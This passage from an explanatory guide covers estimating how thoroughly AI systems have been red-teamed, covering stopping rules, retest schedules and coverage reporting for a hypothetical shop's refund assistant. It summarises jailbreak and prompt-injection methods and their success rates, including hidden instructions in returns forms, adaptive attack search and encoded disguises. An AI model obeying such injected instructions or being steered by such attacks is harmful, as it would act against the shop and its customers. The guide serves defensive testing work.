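Good–Turing also assumes that testers draw every attempt independently from the same source, but good testers rarely work that way. Suppose they follow up ten of the 14 failure types seen only once, trying 200 variations in total, and reproduce all ten. Only four types now appear exactly once, so the estimate drops to 4 ÷ 2,200, or 0.18%, even though the testers have not explored any new areas.

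Software researchers call this adaptive bias. It affects fuzzers, programs that send huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and use the results to choose what to send next. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate despite the bias, and improved as the tests went on. But Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that adaptive bias prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. A human red team that drops an unpromising idea after two messages may be more adaptive than AFL, and Böhme's results don't show how well the estimates would work for such a team.

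A team that recalculates its estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop on a day when the estimate is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on the chance of a new failure type that stays valid however often the team checks it, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They imagine a gambler who bets that this chance is below a threshold. The gambler wins a little whenever a test reveals nothing new and loses much more whenever a test reveals a new failure type. As long as the chance is above the threshold, the bets are unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20. If the gambler reaches £20, the team can stop testing.

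Li and colleagues tested this method on records of real coding-agent sessions, where an AI judge had identified 538 types of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. When a cheaper, less accurate judge did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. Which version costs less depends on the relative cost of running the agent and checking its work.

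The bound gives every new failure the same weight, whether it costs £5 or reveals someone's address. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the harm a failure can cause has no upper limit, no sampling method can bound the expected harm from a failure too rare to appear in the sample.

### Planted flaws

A team can also measure how much its testers miss by planting flaws for them to find. Suppose the shop's engineers add ten flaws to a copy of the refund assistant, such as a returns-form reader that obeys instructions in the footer. The testers find six of the ten, along with 12 flaws that nobody planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 60% of the real flaws:

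real flaws ≈ 12 ÷ (6 ÷ 10) = 20

About eight remain. The reasoning is the same as in the capture–recapture estimate of unlisted systems.

With so few planted flaws, the estimate of 20 real flaws is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the testers' success rate runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the number of real flaws between about 14 and 46, even before allowing for luck in finding the 12. The assumption that real and planted flaws are equally hard to find is a bigger worry. If real flaws are half as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found only 30% of them and there are about 40. The real flaws that survive in a product are often ones nobody thought of, and engineers can't plant those, so the estimate of 20 is more likely to be too low than too high.

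The method has an advantage over Good–Turing because testers can adapt their attacks as much as they like. They shouldn't know how many flaws the engineers planted, or they may stop after finding the tenth. The result is useful even without an estimate, since a team that finds none of the ten planted flaws has little reason to trust its clean report on the rest of the system.

### Forecasting from near misses

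An attack that fails 100 times may still have a small chance of success, and testers can use those small chances to forecast what happens at a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating each message's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a batch of 1,000 messages is usually greater than the highest in a batch of 100, and the increase often follows a regular pattern.

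They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line as the number of messages grows tenfold, then tenfold again. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. The invented figures below show a simplified version with two measured points:

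| Number of messages | Score of the worst message | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 11% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small batches and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

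Across all batch sizes, the new method's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were smaller than that factor suggests. A simpler statistical model was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

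Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's internal figures. A customer of an AI vendor may not have those figures and would have to send each message many times. The researchers did this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst message would succeed more than half the time. Sending 1,000 messages to the refund assistant 100 times each would take 100,000 conversations. If fewer than ten messages ever succeeded, the shop would also have too few points to fit the line.

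The method assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the original test, although they expect the method to work at larger scales.

### Attackers who search differently

Good–Turing, planted flaws and extreme-value forecasts all use the testers' search to estimate what it missed. If the testers write only chat messages in English, they could make 2,000 attempts, find no failure that occurred exactly once, and get a Good–Turing estimate of zero. An attacker who hides instructions in returns forms might still succeed on the first try. Planted flaws don't help if the engineers planted them all in the chat, and an extreme-value forecast would describe only the worst English chat message.

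Kaur makes the point mathematically. Suppose an assistant fails only on one group of inputs, which testers almost never use and attackers almost always use. The testers' failure rate can be arbitrarily close to zero while the attackers' success rate is close to 100%. More tests from the same source bring the estimate closer to the testers' rate but give the shop no information about the attackers' rate.

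Li and colleagues' method can correct for a mismatch between testing and use when testers know how much more or less common each kind of task is in use. A shop could use this correction if it deliberately tested expensive orders more often than they occur. It can't use it for future attacks, because nobody knows what attackers will send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could help.

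Attackers also learn from one another. A 0.1% success rate could mean that every message works once in 1,000 tries, or that one message in 1,000 works every time. In the second case, a customer who finds the message can post it online, and soon most attempts will succeed. Testers should resend every successful message many times and report how often it works again.

*AutoPI* showed with Gemini 3.8 Flash that a system can hold up much worse against an attacker restricted to one technique than against a general adaptive one. The shop's best check is to hire a second team with different skills, without showing it the first team's results. If the second team quickly finds several new types of failure, the first team's estimates were too low.

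### A stopping rule and its cost

Software testers often stop when discoveries slow down. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of ending a test when it reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe stopping when the estimated chance of finding anything new falls below a threshold. The shop could write a simple rule of the second kind for one type of attack on the refund assistant:

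1. Nobody changes the assistant during the test.
2. Before the test, the team writes down how it will generate attacks, what counts as a success and how it will sort failures into types.
3. Each attempt is a new conversation with a newly generated attack, whatever happened in earlier ones.
4. The team stops when 530 attempts in a row have revealed no new type of failure.
5. If a tenth type appears first, the team stops, the owner repairs the assistant, and the test starts again.
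6. Two other testers, who haven't seen the results, each spend three days on adaptive attacks.

The number 530 comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. If each attempt still has a 1% or greater chance of finding a new type, the probability of 530 attempts in a row finding nothing new is at most 0.99<sup>530</sup>, or about 0.5%. Step 5 allows at most ten such runs, so the team has at most a 5% chance of stopping too early. This limit applies only to the attacks generated in step 3, so the rule also includes step 6.

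The test takes between 530 and 5,300 attempts. If each conversation uses 20p in model fees and a person spends two minutes checking it, that comes to £106 and 18 hours for 530 attempts, or £1,060 and 177 hours for 5,300. When the goal is a refund, checking the database automatically would save most of those hours. Applying the rule to all nine cells in the shop's attack matrix would multiply both the fees and the hours by nine, so the shop may want to reserve it for tier 3.

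The rule suits systems that fail in only a few ways. In the coding-agent records that Li and colleagues used, about 15% of early sessions revealed a new type, so a team following the rule would reach its tenth type after roughly 70 sessions. A system with that many types of failure needs Li and colleagues' method instead, and thousands of sessions.

Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in 100,000 would take at least 530,000 attempts and cost £106,000 in model fees alone. A daily cap on refunds, enforced inside the refund tool, would probably cost much less and would also limit losses to attackers who search in ways the testers never tried.

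## How often to test again

A team that meets its stopping rule in March has a reliable result for the refund assistant as it was in March. By September the result may be out of date because the shop has edited the assistant, the vendor has changed the underlying model, or someone has published a better attack.

### Changes the organisation makes

The shop might fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the shop's own examples, to make its replies sound friendlier. Even harmless examples could weaken the model's safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers had trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests. No request in their test set succeeded against it. After they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from a public collection, 66.96% succeeded. Using 5,000 examples instead raised the rate only slightly, to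 67.88%.

The researchers did the safety training themselves, and a commercial vendor's training may hold up better, so 67% is not a forecast for the shop. But earlier studies found the same kind of damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one in which training on school maths problems weakened a Llama 2 model's safeguards, and another in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tended to do the most harm. An employee choosing training examples would have no reason to avoid ones like these.

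The damage is also easy to miss. *SPQR* (2025) found that image-generation models began producing harmful output again after harmless fine-tuning, while image quality often stayed the same or improved. In those cases, a developer who checked only image quality would have approved the new version.

### Changes the supplier makes

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, and used two attack methods on all three. In the first, an attack model tried several wordings of each request and developed the promising ones. In the second, the attack model reworded each request persuasively and sent it once. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

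| Model | Adaptive search | One persuasive message | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 is a minor update to Fable 5, but if the shop had switched to it and kept the old test result, its figure would have been about a third of the figure for the new version. Some other results improved with the update, including the success rate under adaptive search for requests that endangered children, which fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

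The comparison is flawed because Franco used a newer attack model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both columns by a similar factor, but persuasion rose about 18-fold and adaptive search less than twofold. This argument is not conclusive, because a stronger attack model could help persuasion more. A single message depends entirely on how well the model writes, while an adaptive search can recover from a poor first attempt. Franco claims only that the change was for the worse, not that its size is reliable.

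Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found a similar reversal in Google's Gemma models. An automated search for attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time on the first generation, 19.0% on the second, 33.7% on the third and 12.3% on the fourth. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for statistical significance. However, every run on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disrupted its safety training.

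Over several years, models have generally become harder to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. *SoK* (2026) reports that, among models released from 2023 to 2025, the more recent ones were much harder to attack, although the most advanced attacks still succeeded more than half the time. This trend is weak evidence that any single update makes a model harder to attack, because the average can improve while some releases get worse.

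### New attacks

A result can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because stronger attacks become known. Franco tried six fixed disguises on Opus 4.8, such as encoding a request or presenting it as an encyclopaedia article, and they succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. Adaptive search succeeded against 8.52% of requests on the same model. A team that knew only the disguises would have thought the model could resist almost any attack.

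Both kinds of attack were public before Franco's test, so the comparison does not measure how quickly new ones appear. Iyer and colleagues counted 1,133 new attacks, which gives a rough estimate of nearly one a day, though most were variations on known types. The shop does not need to retest daily, but a year-old test will have missed several hundred published attacks.

### Three ways to set the frequency

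The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, such as one test a year. It is easy to budget for and to audit, and each test covers changes that nobody reported as well as attacks published since the last one. But the test dates don't depend on when the system changes. If the shop tests in January and the vendor replaces the model in February, customers use an untested version for 11 months.

The shop could instead retest a system whenever someone makes a material change to it. This focuses the testers' time where new risks arise, but it depends on people reporting their changes, including the vendor's staff. It also gives owners a reason to describe a change as minor. A system that doesn't change is never retested, even if attackers have since learned new techniques.

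Under continuous testing, a program attacks the system every day or after every edit, and experts test it more deeply from time to time. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes a commercial example. ASAPP, a vendor of customer-service AI, runs automated tests for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. The company also claims to fix weaknesses automatically in real time, but the announcement gives no results a buyer could use to check this.

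### How long customers use a tested version

A simple model helps in choosing an interval. Suppose material changes to the refund assistant arrive at random, *λ* (lambda) times a year on average, and testers test it every *T* years. Just after a test, customers are using a tested version. The probability that nobody has changed it *t* years later is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Averaging this probability over the whole interval gives the share of time for which customers use a tested version:

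share = (1 ÷ *T*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> e<sup>−*λt*</sup> d*t* = (1 − e<sup>−*λT*</sup>) ÷ (*λT*)

With four changes a year, *λ* is 4:

| Time between tests | Average changes between tests (*λT*) | Share of time on a tested version |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 12 | 8% |
| One year | 4 | 25% |
| Three months | 1 | 63% |
| One month | 0.33 | 85% |
| One week | 0.08 | 96% |

The annual figure is low because the first change comes three months after a test on average, and the other nine months are mostly untested. Moving from annual to quarterly tests adds 38 percentage points for three extra tests a year, while moving from monthly to weekly adds 11 points for 40 extra tests.

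The share depends only on *λT*, so a system that changes more often needs testing more often. If developers edit the assistant's instructions every week, monthly tests cover only 23% of the time.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant average rate, that each test is instantaneous and covers the version then in use, and that any change makes the whole result out of date. Real changes often come in bunches. Three edits in one week make a result out of date only once, so the formula underestimates the share. It overestimates the share if testing takes weeks, or if the owner repairs the assistant after a test and nobody tests the repair. It also doesn't account for new attacks.

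Under the same assumptions, suppose each change triggers a new test, which testers finish two weeks later. Customers then use an untested version only if a change occurred in the past two weeks, so the share of time on a tested version is e<sup>−4 × 2/52</sup>, or 86%. That is about as good as monthly testing, with around four tests a year instead of 12. But if half the changes go unreported and nothing else triggers a test, the share falls to about 43%. Also testing every high-risk system quarterly would limit how long an unreported change goes untested.

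### Events that trigger a retest

Companies that handle payment cards already have a list of triggers, in a security standard called PCI DSS. PCI SSC's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?*, from the council that maintains the standard, includes new software, major upgrades, changes in how card data flows and changes of supplier. An AI system needs a lower threshold, because one new sentence in its instructions could matter as much as a software upgrade. A list for the refund assistant might look like this:

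| Event | Who reports it | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or fine-tuning | Vendor, under its contract, or the shop's developer | The full standard for the risk tier |
| Edited instruction or filter | Developer who edits it | Automated attacks and honest requests |
| New tool or wider permission | Whoever grants the access | The tool directly, then attacks that combine it with existing tools |
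| New data source, or new people able to edit one | Owner of the data | Hidden instructions and access rules |
| Assistant opened to a new group of users | Head of customer service | Threat model and risk tier, then any attacks they add |
| Successful attack by a customer | Fraud or customer-service staff | The attack and variations on it, in every system with the same component |
| Serious new attack published | Security team | That attack, on every system it could affect |

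The organisation should name a person and a deadline for each row. The Federal Reserve guidance on bank models recommends identifying who is responsible for each activity, from development to monitoring. It also recommends continued monitoring of models bought from vendors, which the bank may not be able to inspect.

Vendors are the least reliable at reporting changes, because they may not think a change is worth announcing. If the vendor offers fixed model versions, the shop can stay on one and test its replacement before switching. Otherwise, it can send the assistant the same set of attacks every day and investigate when the results shift.

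Someone other than the system's owner should decide whether a change is material, for the same reason that someone else assigns the risk tier.

### Intervals in existing rules

Several existing rules set a frequency for similar work, but most were written for other purposes and none sets how often to attack an AI system. The card-payment wording below comes from WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*, a copy of one requirement in PCI DSS. The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) is the relevant article of DORA, an EU law on how financial firms withstand cyberattacks and computer failures. Contrarian AI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12* quotes the old US guidance on bank models. The last two rows come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which covers large developers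 of the most powerful AI models.

| Rule | Wording on frequency | Status in October 2026 | Written for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS penetration tests | "At least once every 12 months" and "After any significant infrastructure or application upgrade or change" | In force, as version 4.0.1 | No |
| DORA threat-led penetration tests | "at least every 3 years", unless the regulator asks for a different frequency | In force since January 2025 | No |
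| US bank model review (2011) | "at least annually but more frequently if warranted" | Rescinded in April 2026 | No |
| US bank model validation (2026) | Varies with "frequency and scope of model changes", among other factors | Current but unenforceable | Partly, but it excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Illinois audits of AI developers | "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" | Enacted; starts in 2028 | Yes |
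| AI developers' published safety frameworks, under the Illinois law | Review "at least once per year" | Enacted; starts in 2028 | Yes |

These intervals apply to very different amounts of work. DORA's three-year tests are advanced exercises for selected financial firms. FMA's *DORA*, from the Austrian financial regulator, says the law also calls for tests of critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes, incidents and upgrades. The shop could do the same, with an expert exercise at long intervals and simpler tests in between.

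PCI DSS also sets shorter testing intervals for some controls. Service providers that use barriers to separate card data from the rest of their network must test those barriers at least every six months, according to PCI SSC's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. The shop might likewise test the £100 limit inside its refund tool more often than the rest of the assistant, because so much depends on it.

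Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complied with the state's frontier AI safety law, including the developer's own safety framework, but they do not have to attack any models. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each Illinois framework must explain how the developer decides that it has modified a model substantially enough to publish a new report on it, but the law lets developers choose the criterion.

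US bank regulators have moved away from a fixed interval. The 2011 guidance asked for an annual review, which could conclude that the existing validation was still sufficient. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), one regulator told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require a full validation every year, so some people had apparently read it that way. Orrick reports that the old guidance led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation cycles, and that industry feedback suggested it was being applied more rigidly than intended. Banks' experience is a reason to be careful with a company rule such as "red-team every system annually", because staff may come to treat meeting the date as the purpose of the testing.

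### Repeating known attacks

Frequent automated testing has a similar problem, since a program can run the same attacks every night and report success. Franco's fixed disguises would have produced reassuring results on Opus 4.8 for as long as anyone ran them. Someone also has to maintain the program and read its reports, and in a small team that person may be the expert who would otherwise look for new attacks.

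Mitra's results support this objection. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks developed against one generation of Gemma succeeded when replayed on another. If the shop had saved its attacks on Gemma 2 and replayed them on Gemma 3, the success rate would have fallen from about 19% to below 7%. That would look like an improvement, but a fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3. *REPRO* (2026) reports, however, that attacks found on xAI's Grok 2 often worked on later versions with little adaptation, though the researchers did not measure how often.

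A fixed test can still catch a decline in robustness if its attacks are varied and were not developed against one particular model. Mitra also sent each Gemma model the same 400 harmful requests, with no attempt to improve them. About 21 succeeded on Gemma 2 and 45 on Gemma 3, a difference too large to explain by chance if the requests are independent. These requests are a static benchmark, and they show Gemma 3 as the weakest generation, although Mitra writes that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall in robustness entirely. A test that sent one message per request would also have detected the jump in persuasion that Franco measured.

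Such a test is cheap. At 20p a conversation, 400 attacks on the refund assistant cost £80, or £4,160 a year if the shop runs them weekly and uses the database for most of the checking. By comparison, the adaptive part of the shop's stopping rule takes six tester-days, so repeating it after four changes a year would take 24 tester-days.

The shop should not bring the experts back for every small shift in the results. If the true success rate stays at 5%, the number of successes in 400 attacks will usually fall between 12 and 28, so 26 successes in one week are no reason for alarm. The shop can rerun the test when the count is high and call in the experts if it stays high.

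The shop can protect the time its standard reserves for open-ended attacks by fixing a number of days each year and forbidding managers to use them to maintain the automated tests. If the assistant passes the automated test after a small edit, its result can become current again, but the shop should not postpone the experts' next visit.

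## Combining the results into one figure

An organisation that has a list of its AI systems, a standard for testing them and a date for each result can combine these into one figure. The firm in the capture–recapture example has 60 systems on its register, and a network scan found another ten. Comparing the two lists suggests that about five more exist, for a total of roughly 75, all in use. The firm's testers work from the register and have attacked 54 of the 60 at some time. Thirty of those 54 have a current result, and 18 of the 30 were also tested to the standard for their risk tier.

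| Group | Systems |
|---|---|
| Current result that meets the tier's standard | 18 |
| Current result that falls short of the standard | 12 |
| Out-of-date result | 24 |
| On the register but never tested | 6 |
| Found by the scan and never tested | 10 |
| Estimated to exist but not identified | 5 |
| Total | 75 |

### One firm, five percentages

The firm could truthfully report any of these figures:

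| Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 54 ÷ 60 | 90% | What share of the registered systems have testers ever attacked? |
| 54 ÷ 70 | 77% | What share of the systems the firm knows about have they ever attacked? |
| 54 ÷ 75 | 72% | What share of all its systems, known or not, have they ever attacked? |
| 30 ÷ 75 | 40% | What share of all its systems have a current result? |
| 18 ÷ 75 | 24% | What share have a current result from a test that met the standard? |

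The testing manager can use the 90% figure to see how far the team has got through its list. A board member who heard "90% tested" would probably assume the tests were recent and thorough, but the figure for recent, thorough tests is 24%.

The total of 75 is an estimate, but errors in it have a fairly small effect on the 24% figure. If the true total is between 70 and 81, the rough range calculated earlier, coverage is between 22% and 26%. If the firm also had 20 bought products with embedded AI that neither list could detect, coverage would be 19% (18 of 95). By contrast, changing what counts as tested lowers the figure from 72% to 24%.

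The firm can also write the 24% as a product of four shares:

(70 ÷ 75) × (54 ÷ 70) × (30 ÷ 54) × (18 ÷ 30) = 93% × 77% × 56% × 60% = 24%

The firm can raise the first share by finding more of its systems, the second by testing more of them, the third by retesting sooner and the fourth by testing more thoroughly. It should not average the four shares, because a system has to pass all four stages to count. The average would be about 72%, three times the real coverage.

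The multiplication works only because each share is calculated from the group counted in the previous step. Suppose one department reports that 30 of the 54 tested systems have current results, and another reports that 32 of the 54 met the standard when testers attacked them. From those totals alone, the number of systems that meet both conditions could be anywhere from 8 to 30, so coverage could be anywhere from 11% to 40%. To establish that the number is 18, the firm has to record each system's test date and whether it met the standard.

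### Weighting by risk

The 24% gives a spelling assistant as much weight as an agent that pays suppliers. The firm could instead give high-risk systems more weight. It has assigned a risk tier to each of the 70 systems it knows about. Twenty are high-risk, and 12 of those have a current result that meets the standard, as do six of the other 50. If each high-risk system counts *w* times as much as any other:

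weighted coverage = (12*w* + 6) ÷ (20*w* + 50)

With a weight of five, coverage is 66 ÷ 150, or 44%, compared with 26% (18 of 70) unweighted. The weighted figure is higher because the firm sensibly tested its high-risk systems first. The five unidentified systems are missing from both figures because nobody can assign them a tier. If all five turned out to be high-risk, the weighted figure would fall to 38%.

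The choice of weight has a large effect:

| Weight of a high-risk system | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 59% |

A testing manager with a target of 50% could reach it by raising the weight from five to ten, without any further testing. The people who would have to answer for a loss, such as a risk committee, should therefore choose the weight. They should choose it before anyone calculates the results, and publish it with the figure.

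The committee could base the weight on the expected cost of a successful attack. If it expects that cost to be about £500,000 for a high-risk system and £5,000 for any other, the weight is 100 and coverage is 59%. This is almost the same as the 60% (12 of 20) for high-risk systems alone, which needs no weights and is easier to explain.

A weighted average can also hide gaps in testing the systems that matter most. Readers cannot tell from the 44% that eight high-risk systems lack an adequate current test. Another firm with the same mix of systems could have adequate current tests for only four of its 20 high-risk systems and 46 of the other 50. Its weighted coverage would also be 44%, or (4 × 5 + 46) ÷ 150, but 16 of its high-risk systems would lack an adequate current test.

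The weight also affects what the firm tests next. Suppose a high-risk system takes ten tester-days to test and any other system takes half a day. With ten tester-days, the team could test one high-risk system, which adds 3 percentage points to the weighted figure, or 20 others, which add 13. A team trying to raise the figure quickly would leave the high-risk systems until last unless the weight was above 20. The firm can avoid this by reporting each tier separately and listing the eight systems by name.

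### Systems that share a component

Suppose 25 of the firm's 70 known systems run on the same vendor's model. A full test of each takes ten days, and two of those days go on attacks that would be identical for every system using the model. Running those attacks once would save 48 of the 250 days. Each system would still need the other eight days for testing its own tools and instructions.

The firm should count the shared attacks as a test of the model alone, as with a supplier's test. A system then counts as covered only when both the shared test and its own test are current.

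Two large developers describe testing at both levels. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says that only some of the risks Google tracks are relevant to test in the model, and that Google evaluates applications separately. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of MAI-Image-2, which generates images from text. Microsoft evaluated the model with its safety filters and had people review more than 2,000 of its images. It ran further central evaluations before offering the model on Foundry, a platform where customers build their own applications. Based on the results, it added safeguards, including stricter filtering of images involving children. Teams then added other safeguards when they built the model into Bing Image Creator. In an inventory, this example would count as one component and at least two systems.

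Sharing a model also means that coverage can fall suddenly. If nine of the firm's 18 adequately tested systems run on the vendor's model and the vendor replaces it, coverage drops from 24% to 12% the same day. A flaw in the model could also affect all 25 systems that use it, including those that did well in their own tests. Google runs cross-product evaluations, which check whether one application's known risks have appeared in others.

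### Missing records

Some test records will be incomplete. Of the firm's 12 current results that fall short of the standard, four fall short only because the testers' reports don't list the attacks they tried. The firm could handle these four systems in three ways:

| Treatment of the four systems | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Count them as not meeting the standard | 18 of 75 (24%) |
| Leave them out of both halves of the fraction | 18 of 71 (25%) |
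| Count them as meeting the standard | 22 of 75 (29%) |

Leaving out the systems with missing records makes little difference here, but it becomes misleading when many records are missing. If the firm had complete records for only 20 systems, and 18 of those met the standard, leaving out the rest would give 90%. The systems left out are probably less likely to meet the standard, because owners who tested their systems properly are more likely to have kept the paperwork.

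The safest rule is to count unknowns as failures in the main figure and show how many there are. This also gives owners a reason to find missing reports. The same rule can apply to other gaps. If nobody recorded a system's last change, its result does not count as current, and a system without a tier belongs in the highest one until somebody assesses it.

### Systems under construction and retired systems

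Systems still in development need testing before launch, but the firm can report them on a separate line instead of including them in the main figure. If it included them, starting nine new projects would raise its total to 84 and lower its coverage to 21%, even though no customer could reach the new systems. A project should move into the main figure as soon as it handles real data, has real users or can act outside its test environment, even if the firm still calls it a prototype.

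For new systems, a more useful measure is the share that met the standard on the day they launched. If the firm launched five systems this quarter and four had been adequately tested before launch, the launch figure is 80%. That figure could be high for several quarters before overall coverage changed much, because most of the 75 systems are older.

The firm should remove retired systems from both the numerator and the denominator, but only once they are fully switched off. An assistant that has disappeared from the website may still have a working API key and access to customer records, so someone should confirm that the firm has revoked both. If the firm had 78 systems last quarter, 18 of them adequately tested, and has since switched off three untested ones, coverage rises from 23% to 24%. The rise is legitimate, because attackers can no longer use those three systems, but readers should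 be able to see that it did not come from testing.

### A one-page report

The firm can put the main figure and its context on one page. Every number here is invented:

| Item | Position on 30 September |
|---|---|
| Standard used | Version 2 |
| AI systems in use | About 75: 60 registered, 10 found by the scan, about 5 unidentified |
| Adequate, current tests | 18 of 75 (24%); 22% to 26% if the total is between 70 and 81 |
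| High-risk systems | 12 of 20 (60%); the other eight appear below by name, with owners and test dates |
| Other known systems | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Tested at any time | 54 of 75 (72%) |
| Incomplete test reports | 4, which could raise coverage to 22 of 75 (29%) |
| Oldest result | 11 months among the 18; 31 months among all 54 |
| Open findings | 11 serious flaws in seven systems, the oldest open for 43 days |
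| Most widely shared component | One vendor's model, in 25 systems |
| Left out | 9 systems under construction; 12 spelling and grammar tools, exempted by the risk committee |
| Last quarter | 15 of 78 (19%); since then five systems gained an adequate current test, two lost theirs and the firm retired three |

The counts matter because a percentage can make a small change look large. One additional adequate test of a high-risk system would raise that tier's figure by five percentage points, which might look like a trend on a chart.

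Listing the exclusions lets readers who disagree with them recalculate the figure. Someone who thinks the 12 spelling tools should count can add them to the total and get 18 of 87, or 21%. There might be a good reason to count them, for example if staff paste confidential contracts into them.

Open findings appear alongside coverage because coverage does not depend on whether the attacks succeeded. A board that sees 24% coverage and 11 serious flaws may reasonably decide to pay for repairs before more tests. But if open findings fall to zero while testing also falls, the drop may only reflect the reduced testing.

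The last row shows both gains and losses. A net gain of three systems could mean that three gained an adequate test and none lost one, or that 20 gained one and 17 lost theirs. In the second case, the firm's testing barely keeps up with changes to its systems, and changing them less often might help more than hiring another tester.

### What large companies publish

Microsoft and Google both publish counts of red-teaming work, but neither gives the total number of AI systems alongside its count. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists 67 operations by its central AI Red Team in 2024. For 2025, Microsoft reports more than 100. The increase is evidence that the team did more work, but it does not show that coverage rose, because the number of Microsoft's AI products may have grown faster.

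The 2026 report also says that Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI before release from July 2025 to June 2026. The company's coverage can't be calculated by dividing the 100 operations by these 2,500 reviews, which would give 4%, because the periods and units differ. The operations took place in calendar 2025, so the two periods overlap by only six months. One operation can also cover several products. SC Media reports that 80 of the team's earlier operations covered 100 products. The report variously describes the 2,500 as features or products, releases, and cases that staff submitted for guidance, so it is unclear what was counted.

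The 4% would also leave out much of the testing, because Microsoft's central team handles the highest-risk systems and product teams red-team their own systems before release. A count of the central team's operations is therefore weak evidence of how many systems nobody has attacked.

Microsoft comes closest to a coverage figure when it says that the 67 operations included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its family of small models. That is a claim of 100% coverage for each group. An outsider could check the Phi claim against Microsoft's public releases, but the flagship claim is harder to check because Microsoft decides which models are flagships. Neither claim shows how many of the products built on those models were tested separately.

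Published results can be equally hard to interpret. Microsoft reports that custom evaluations of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks. It gives no attack success rate in that account and does not say what the resistance was higher than.

In February 2025 Google reported that its Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for harmful output, had conducted over 150 exercises, but did not say over what period. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives over 350 for 2025 alone. If the first number covers several years, the team's annual output grew much more than the two totals suggest. The numbers also don't show that Google tests more than Microsoft, because a Google "exercise" and a Microsoft "operation" may involve very different amounts of work. Google also has a separate red team for security, whose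 work neither count includes.

These companies may have good reasons not to publish more. A list of untested products would help attackers, and a company that counts strictly might be embarrassed to report a lower percentage than one that counts loosely. But a company could publish how many systems it has in each risk tier and how many were tested to a stated standard, without naming any. Microsoft appears to have some of the necessary records, since it describes keeping inventories of its models and services and using internal tools to track adversarial testing.

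Surveys do not fill the gap. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, announced in July that red teaming had moved "from minority to majority practice in a single year", with 61% of practitioners now using AI in red-team work, up from 33%. This is the share of practitioners who use AI to help them attack systems, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of AI systems that have been attacked. The survey polled 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners and had 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. The announcement does not give the wording of the question.

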